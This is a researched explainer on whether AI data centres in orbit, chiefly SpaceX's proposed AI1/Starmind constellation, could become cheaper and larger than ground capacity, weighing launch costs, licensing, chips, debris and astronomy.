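SpaceX's published figures for AI1, at about 70 kW per ton, already fall short of this, but they would still make the prediction easier to meet than most studies suggest. With Forethought's $3,300 per kilowatt for building the satellite, its 38% allowance for failures, and its cheapest ground site, a design weighing 35 kg per kilowatt would match the ground site's cost at a launch price of about $140 per kilogram. AI1, at 14 kg per kilowatt, would match it at about $340, or at $270 if its mass is divided by the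 120 kW it can sustain instead of its 150 kW peak. SpaceX could launch for less than that by reusing only the booster, so it wouldn't need a fully reusable Starship.

For orbit to become cheaper by early 2029, AI1 would have to stay as light as SpaceX says, although its solar panels alone may make up well over half its mass. SpaceX would have to build each satellite for about $500,000, excluding chips, and fly Starship regularly and cheaply. The chips would also have to survive. By the start of December 2026, Starship had reached orbit only twice (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*), and no AI1 had flown.

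Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit would cost from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but the range agrees with BCG's. Forethought is more hopeful. In May 2026 it reported that it thinks orbit could become competitive in three to five years if Starship stays roughly on schedule. But even SpaceX told investors that its timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

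Musk's prediction is therefore very unlikely to come true by 2028 and unlikely by 2029. It is more plausible in the early 2030s, mainly for SpaceX's own satellites answering users' requests. SpaceX may build in orbit before doing so is cheaper than building on Earth, so a large SpaceX constellation would not prove that Musk was right about cost. Forethought points out that the company could accept early losses to secure the market while no competitor can launch as cheaply.

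### How much free power can save

The strongest objection to the economic case for orbit is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a 1 GW site at about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. That is 8% of Forethought's total for a grid-connected data centre. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would cost more to launch than it saved on electricity over those five years unless the launch price fell below $75 per kilogram. For AI1, the price would have to fall below about $210 per kilogram.

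A data center in orbit also avoids the cost of a building, a cooling plant and a grid connection, so it could save more than the electricity bill. But even if the satellites and their launches were free, a company would save only about 30%, because it would still have to buy the chips. In Forethought's most optimistic scenario, with launch at $50 per kilogram and far lighter hardware, the saving is 18%. That saving could disappear if chips failed more often or worked less efficiently in orbit.

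The objection is weaker where power is expensive. Tomaswick reports that, at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs the same as on the ground once electricity reaches about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is over three times what industrial users pay in states such as Texas, and more than the 21 cents they pay in California. Orbit also compares better for a company that can't get gas turbines, since Forethought's off-grid site with full battery backup costs $7.5 billion more than orbit at the same launch price.

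The all-solar site is expensive mostly because of its batteries, and battery prices are falling quickly. Forethought assumes a battery price of $175 per kilowatt-hour. At $50, the launch price at which Starlink-type panels match the cost of the site's power supply would drop from $1,090 per kilogram to about $520. The site with gas backup uses fewer batteries, so the same change would lower its threshold only from $250 to $200. If solar panels on the ground also cost half the assumed price, that threshold would be about $115. Cheaper solar cells would help satellites too, but a satellite needs fewer of them and hardly any batteries, so it would save less.

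## How fast computing could be put into orbit

Even if computing were already cheaper in orbit than on the ground, SpaceX could not put much of it there under its current launch approvals. US regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates would carry roughly 0.5 GW of computing. Reaching Elon Musk's target of 100 GW a year would take thousands of launches, hundreds of thousands of satellites and about four times as many AI chips as memory makers can currently supply memory for.

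### Musk's arithmetic

In the calculation that van Berkel quotes, the target assumes launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne. That would take 5,000 Starship launches a year at 200 tonnes each, or about 6,700 (18 a day) at the 150 tonnes that Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to carry.

The number of launches depends heavily on the power per tonne. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX makes 1,095 launches in 2031 and puts roughly 4 GW into orbit. At 150 tonnes each, those launches carry 164,000 tonnes, so each tonne provides about 24 kW, a quarter of Musk's figure:

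| Power per tonne | Mass for 100 GW | Launches of 150 tonnes | Launches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: 100 kW | 1.0 million tonnes | 6,700 | 18 |
| AI1 at peak power: 70 kW | 1.4 million tonnes | 9,500 | 26 |
| AI1 at sustained power: 56 kW | 1.8 million tonnes | 11,900 | 33 |
| Forethought's slow scenario: 24 kW | 4.1 million tonnes | 27,400 | 75 |

SpaceX's own loading estimate is closer to the table's bottom row than its top row. The company expects one Starship to carry 30 to 50 AI1 satellites, according to InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026). At 120 kW each, that is 3.6 to 6 MW per launch, so 100 GW would take about 17,000 to 28,000 launches. Fifty satellites would weigh only about 105 tonnes at AI1's implied mass of 2.1 tonnes each, so either they fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit, or they are heavier than the published figures suggest.

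Forethought's fast scenario has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030, after a year with more than 10,000 launches. If 10,000 launches carried all of it, each would have to deliver 10 MW, compared with 3.7 MW in the slow scenario. Lighter hardware and larger cargoes could make up most of the difference. Forethought's most optimistic cost estimate assumes equipment 54% lighter than on the ground, instead of 17%, which would multiply the power per launch by 1.8. A 200-tonne cargo would raise it by another third, to about 9 MW. But if SpaceX flew 10,000 times a year for three years, it could reach 100 GW without lighter hardware.

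### Where the projects stood in December 2026

Starship made its fifteenth test flight on 13 November 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). The ship circled the Earth 14 times, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it the next day in SpaceX's first attempt to catch a ship. The booster turned away from the tower after a low-fuel alarm and ended up in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights and had twice reflown a used booster.

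Musk wants 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, according to Wall. The rocket has flown 15 times since its first test in April 2023. SpaceX has never reflown a ship, and the low launch prices depend on doing so. Greenwood (2026) points out in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that engineers still have to examine the heat shield and engines.

SpaceX plans to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. Its share prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date for deploying AI satellites, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX also warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence about the odds. SpaceX's launch record is a better measure of the task.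 Fortune reports that the company has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, and Musk's plan requires 135 times that amount every year.

The FCC licensed the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on narrower terms than the company requested. SpaceX applied in January 2026 for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km and asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC capped the orbits at 1,002 km and kept the deadlines. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033 and a tenth of them by November 2035, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

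The FCC has also accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for satellites below 600 km. Four of the six permitted altitude bands need further approval, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, Canales (2026) finds that SpaceX's own layout places nearly all the satellites above 600 km. SpaceX therefore has permission to start building the constellation but still needs further approval for most of it.

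SpaceX's rivals are further behind. The FCC was still reviewing their applications in late November (David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 satellites (Marcy, 2026, *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*), and Blue Origin for 51,600. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. If Blue Origin's satellites weighed as much as AI1, launching all 51,600 would take about 2,400 New Glenn flights.

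Google and the satellite company Planet Labs planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, according to The Next Web. Google launched one in October 2026. Twelve Chinese computing satellites have been in orbit since May 2025, the first of a planned 2,800. Marcy also cites a five-year plan for space data centres from China's main state-owned space contractor. Forethought estimates that the Long March 9, China's closest equivalent to Starship, is unlikely to fly before 2030.

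### Launch permits and rocket factories

Better satellites would do little to overcome the limit of 145 launches a year. At AI1's peak power and 150 tonnes per launch, those launches would carry 1.5 GW a year. Even at Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne, with 200 tonnes per launch, they would carry only 2.9 GW a year.

Computing satellites would also compete with other cargo for launches. SpaceX wants 100,000 of its next Starlink satellites in orbit, each weighing about 2 tonnes. If they last five years, replacing them would take 20,000 satellites a year, or about 270 Starship launches, nearly twice the present annual limit. Each of NASA's planned Moon landings also needs several launches to refuel the lander.

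Forethought thinks regulators will probably raise the limit on launches. Two presidential orders in 2025 told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. A few federal agencies can also approve a whole constellation, while a company building on the ground has to deal with local authorities at every site. But Forethought estimates that the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbit to provide a large share of computing. People near the launch sites who accept three launches a week may object to fifteen a day.

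The number of rockets needed depends on how soon each can fly again and how many flights it survives. Forethought's slow scenario assumes that SpaceX has built 18 Starships by 2031 and that each flies every six days. That gives 1,095 launches a year, or about 61 per ship. This is more optimistic than it looks, because Forethought's own estimate of $50 per kilogram assumes only 25 flights per ship. At 25 flights each, the 18 ships would put about 1.6 GW into orbit instead of 4 GW.

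The fast scenario requires at least 48 Starships by early 2028, each flying about once a day. SpaceX's quickest turnaround so far is nine days, with a Falcon booster that never reaches orbit. If each ship lasted 25 flights, SpaceX would also have to build 400 ships a year to fly 10,000 times a year, more than its eventual goal of about 365. If each ship lasted 100 flights, SpaceX would need to build only 100 a year, which is more realistic for a factory, but it hasn't shown that a ship can survive anywhere near 100 flights.

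### Satellites, solar cells and chips

SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. The satellites in its new licence average 175 kW, so adding 100 GW a year would take about 570,000 of them annually, about 230 times the number launched in 2025. The slow scenario's 4 GW would take about 23,000, or nine times the 2025 number. Each of these satellites would also be larger and more complicated than a Starlink.

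Solar cells would be a serious limit only if the satellites needed the radiation-resistant kind that most spacecraft carry. Those cost $50 to $100 per watt, so 100 GW of them would cost at least $5 trillion. They are usually built on germanium wafers, and 100 GW would take roughly 190,000 tonnes of germanium, about a thousand years of present production. Ordinary silicon cells cost $0.20 to $0.50 per watt. They lose power faster, so SpaceX would need about 60% more capacity at launch, but the cells would still cost less than $80 billion. That larger capacity equals about 117 GW by the standard rating for panels on the ground, or 12% of what the world's factories could make each year by 2024. Manufacturers would still have to adapt the panels to survive launch and unfold in orbit.

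Chips are a much tighter limit. Analysts cited by the IEA expect memory makers to support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year until late 2027, and the IEA projects about 20 GW in 2030. At those rates, SpaceX could not put 100 GW into orbit in a year even if it launched every AI chip made that year. At Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the chips and servers alone would cost $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what analysts expect all hyperscalers to spend in total in 2030.

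SpaceX plans a $55 billion chip factory with Intel, according to TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026). The factory might secure SpaceX's own supply, but new factories take years to reach full production. Forethought also expects chip production to limit orbital computing more than launches will, once Starship flies often. While chips are scarce, sending them to orbit would mostly move computing off the ground instead of adding to the total, unless those chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power.

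### Crowding and collisions

A million satellites would be about fifty times as many as now orbit the Earth. They would be concentrated in the few orbits with near-constant sunlight, which are already among the most crowded with debris. Each Starlink satellite makes 35 to 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second.

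Operators would need to agree on traffic rules. A dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator heading north at either dawn or dusk. A satellite that heads north at dawn travels in nearly the opposite direction to one that heads north at dusk, so the two could meet at a relative speed of about 15 km per second, whereas satellites going the same way pass each other slowly. Separate altitudes would keep the two groups apart, but only while every satellite can steer.

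The risk that existing debris poses to each satellite doesn't grow with the size of the fleet, so Forethought regards that debris as a modest threat. But a larger fleet also produces more dead satellites. If 1% of a million satellites could no longer be steered, there would be 10,000 drifting objects, nearly as many as the current Starlink fleet. Each collision could create thousands of fragments, which could hit other satellites and create more fragments, a runaway process called Kessler syndrome.

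A dead satellite remains a danger for longer at higher altitudes. At 500 km, thin air drags it down within a few years. Near 1,000 km, an ordinary satellite can stay up for centuries, although AI1 would come down sooner because of its large panels. The FCC's 600 km limit is therefore a sensible precaution, but it leaves SpaceX to choose between lower bands, which have less room, and higher ones, which require a reliable way to remove satellites that no longer respond.

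### Astronomy and the upper atmosphere

The American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's licence and said the decision would undermine decades of federal spending on observatories. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC it was working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to keep its laser links from disturbing telescopes.

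In Marcy's study, Starlink satellites with 105 square metres of panels appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5, just too faint for the naked eye (lower magnitudes are brighter). If brightness grows in proportion to panel area, AI1, with 600 square metres, would appear at about magnitude 4 to 5.5, visible under a dark sky. If a million satellites orbited at 600 km, an average of about 40,000 would be above the horizon at any place, compared with about 4,500 visible stars. Many would be too low or too distant to see, and SpaceX could darken or tilt them to make them fainter. But they would be concentrated near the line between day and night, so more would be overhead around dawn and dusk.

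Marcy's concern is single structures that produce 5 GW, like Starcloud's proposed station. A solar array 4 km wide would look almost as large as the Moon and shine about 100 times as brightly as the brightest stars. People could see it for 90 minutes after sunset, and even in daylight near dawn and dusk. This is a strong objection to giant stations but doesn't apply to separate satellites. Darker panels would not help infrared astronomers with either design, because every satellite has to radiate its heat. Van Berkel adds that Starlink satellites already leak radio noise into observations.

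Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, where their aluminium turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide. US government scientists simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year. According to van Berkel's summary of the results, the particles collected outside the tropics at heights of 10 to 30 km, changed temperatures higher up by about 1.5 °C and weakened the springtime ozone hole. If SpaceX's licensed satellites had the same sustained power per tonne as AI1, replacing a million of them every five years would bring down about 600,000 tonnes a year, sixty times the simulated amount.

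Nobody knows whether the effects would be sixty times as large, or whether the harmful ones would outweigh the rest. Operators could avoid the problem by pushing old satellites into higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun. That would take extra fuel, and according to Canales the FCC has put off deciding whether to allow it. Soot from launches is negligible now but could matter at thousands of flights a year. Forethought estimates that building and replacing an orbital constellation would emit at most a twentieth as much carbon as data centres running on gas-fired grid power, though a fully renewable site on the ground would emit less than either.

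### When orbit could carry a tenth of new capacity

The date depends as much on construction on the ground as on Starship. The table uses three rates for the ground. The first, 25 GW a year, is roughly the IEA's projection for 2030 with cooling included. The second, 100 GW a year, is slightly more than Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect in the United States alone. In the last column, AI's capacity on the ground keeps doubling every fourteen months:

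| Computing added in orbit | Ground adds 25 GW a year | Ground adds 100 GW a year | Ground keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW a year, at 145 launches | never | never | never |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 2031 | 2034 | never |
| SpaceX's licence deadlines | 2034 | 2036 | never |
| Forethought's fast scenario | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 to 2030 only |

The second row assumes that orbital additions double every two years after 2031, because Forethought gives no figures beyond that year. The third row assumes that SpaceX launches at a steady pace between deadlines. The last row spreads 100 GW evenly over 2028, 2029 and 2030. This keeps orbit's share in the last column above 10% for those three years, but the share falls to about 7% in 2031 unless SpaceX speeds up further.

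The fast scenario is close to impossible because it needs 10,000 launches in 2028, the year SpaceX hopes to begin deploying AI satellites. The slow scenario is plausible if Starship becomes rapidly reusable around 2030, but it also needs ships that survive dozens of flights and a sevenfold increase in permitted launches. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, while Forethought finds it credible that much or even most new computing could go into orbit during the 2030s. If construction on the ground levels off, it is possible that a tenth of new computing will go into orbit by the middle of the 2030s, but a majority would require SpaceX to overcome every limit on launches, chips and debris at about the same time.

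If demand on the ground keeps doubling, computing in orbit will fall behind. To keep orbit's share constant, SpaceX would have to add about 80% more capacity each year than the year before. Orbit would therefore contribute least in the scenario where Earth runs short of electricity soonest.

### Why launching from Earth becomes a limit

At a constant launch rate, capacity in orbit eventually stops growing, because new satellites only replace old ones. If satellites last five years, capacity would level off at 500 GW with launches of 100 GW a year. Musk has also said there is "a path to launching 1TW/year from Earth". At that rate, capacity would level off at 5 TW, about 40% more than the world's current electricity generation and a tenth of the median estimate for solar farms on land.

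Keeping 53 TW of computing in orbit, the same amount as in that estimate for land, would require launching 10.6 TW of new satellites a year. At Musk's 100 kW per tonne, each year's satellites would weigh 106 million tonnes, more than the world's yearly output of aluminium. Starship would have to launch once a minute, carrying 200 tonnes each time. About a fifth of each rocket's 4,500 tonnes of propellant is methane, so the launches would burn nearly a fifth as much natural gas as the world now produces. The mass burning up on re-entry would be about 10,000 times the amount in the government simulation.

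Room in low orbit is also limited. Seen from the Sun, the dawn-dusk orbits in SpaceX's licence form a ring around the Earth 500 km wide, with an area of 22 million square kilometres. Panels like AI1's would produce 5,600 TW if they filled this ring. Filling even 1% of it would be extremely crowded and would produce 56 TW, slightly more than the median estimate for land. Low orbit might therefore double the power available for computing, but only higher orbits, or orbits around the Sun, would have room for much more.

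### From Earth's ceilings to the Sun's output

The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. The most plausible large ceilings on Earth are around 100 TW, or 10¹⁴ watts, so the Sun's output is 3.86 trillion times as large. The number of doublings between them is:

ln(3.86 × 10¹²) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 42

Forethought's statement that orbital computing could grow to a billion times the Earth's ceiling refers to this whole output, compared with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. These are the stages in between:

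| Sunlight collected | Doublings above 100 TW | Years, doubling every 14 months | Years, tripling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that reaches the Earth | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| All that crosses a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit | 23 | 26 | 71 |
| The Sun's entire output | 42 | 49 | 132 |

If AI's power demand kept doubling every fourteen months, it would pass 100 TW in 2039 and the Sun's entire output in 2088. At the IEA's growth rate, it would pass the Sun's output in about 2194. Panels turn only part of the light into electricity, so at AI1's efficiency of 18%, demand would exceed what they could supply two and a half doublings earlier. SpaceX told the FCC that its constellation was a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. A million satellites of 175 kW each would provide 175 GW, which would have to double 51 times to match the Sun's output.

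Building more in orbit than rockets can lift from Earth would require material from elsewhere. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed sending lunar rock into space with an electromagnetic launcher and using it to build solar power satellites. Musk has proposed making AI satellites on the Moon in a similar way, and SpaceX's prospectus lists lunar industry among the company's early-stage plans. Escaping the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to escape Earth, and there is no air to slow a launcher's cargo. Lunar rock also contains plenty of silicon and aluminium.

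Chips would be the hardest part to make on the Moon, so the first lunar factories would probably import them and make only the panels and radiators, which account for roughly three-quarters of AI1's estimated mass. This would cut the mass launched from Earth to about a quarter, allowing two more doublings, or two years and four months of growth at the fast rate. Going much further would require machines that can build chips and copies of themselves from local material, which nobody has built even on Earth.

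Asteroids could supply far more. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. At AI1's 3.5 kg per square metre of panel, that is enough to build satellites that would catch about 0.24% of the Sun's light at Earth's distance from the Sun. If demand doubled every fourteen months, it would use up the belt ten years before demand reached the Sun's full output, unless the satellites were much lighter or closer to the Sun.
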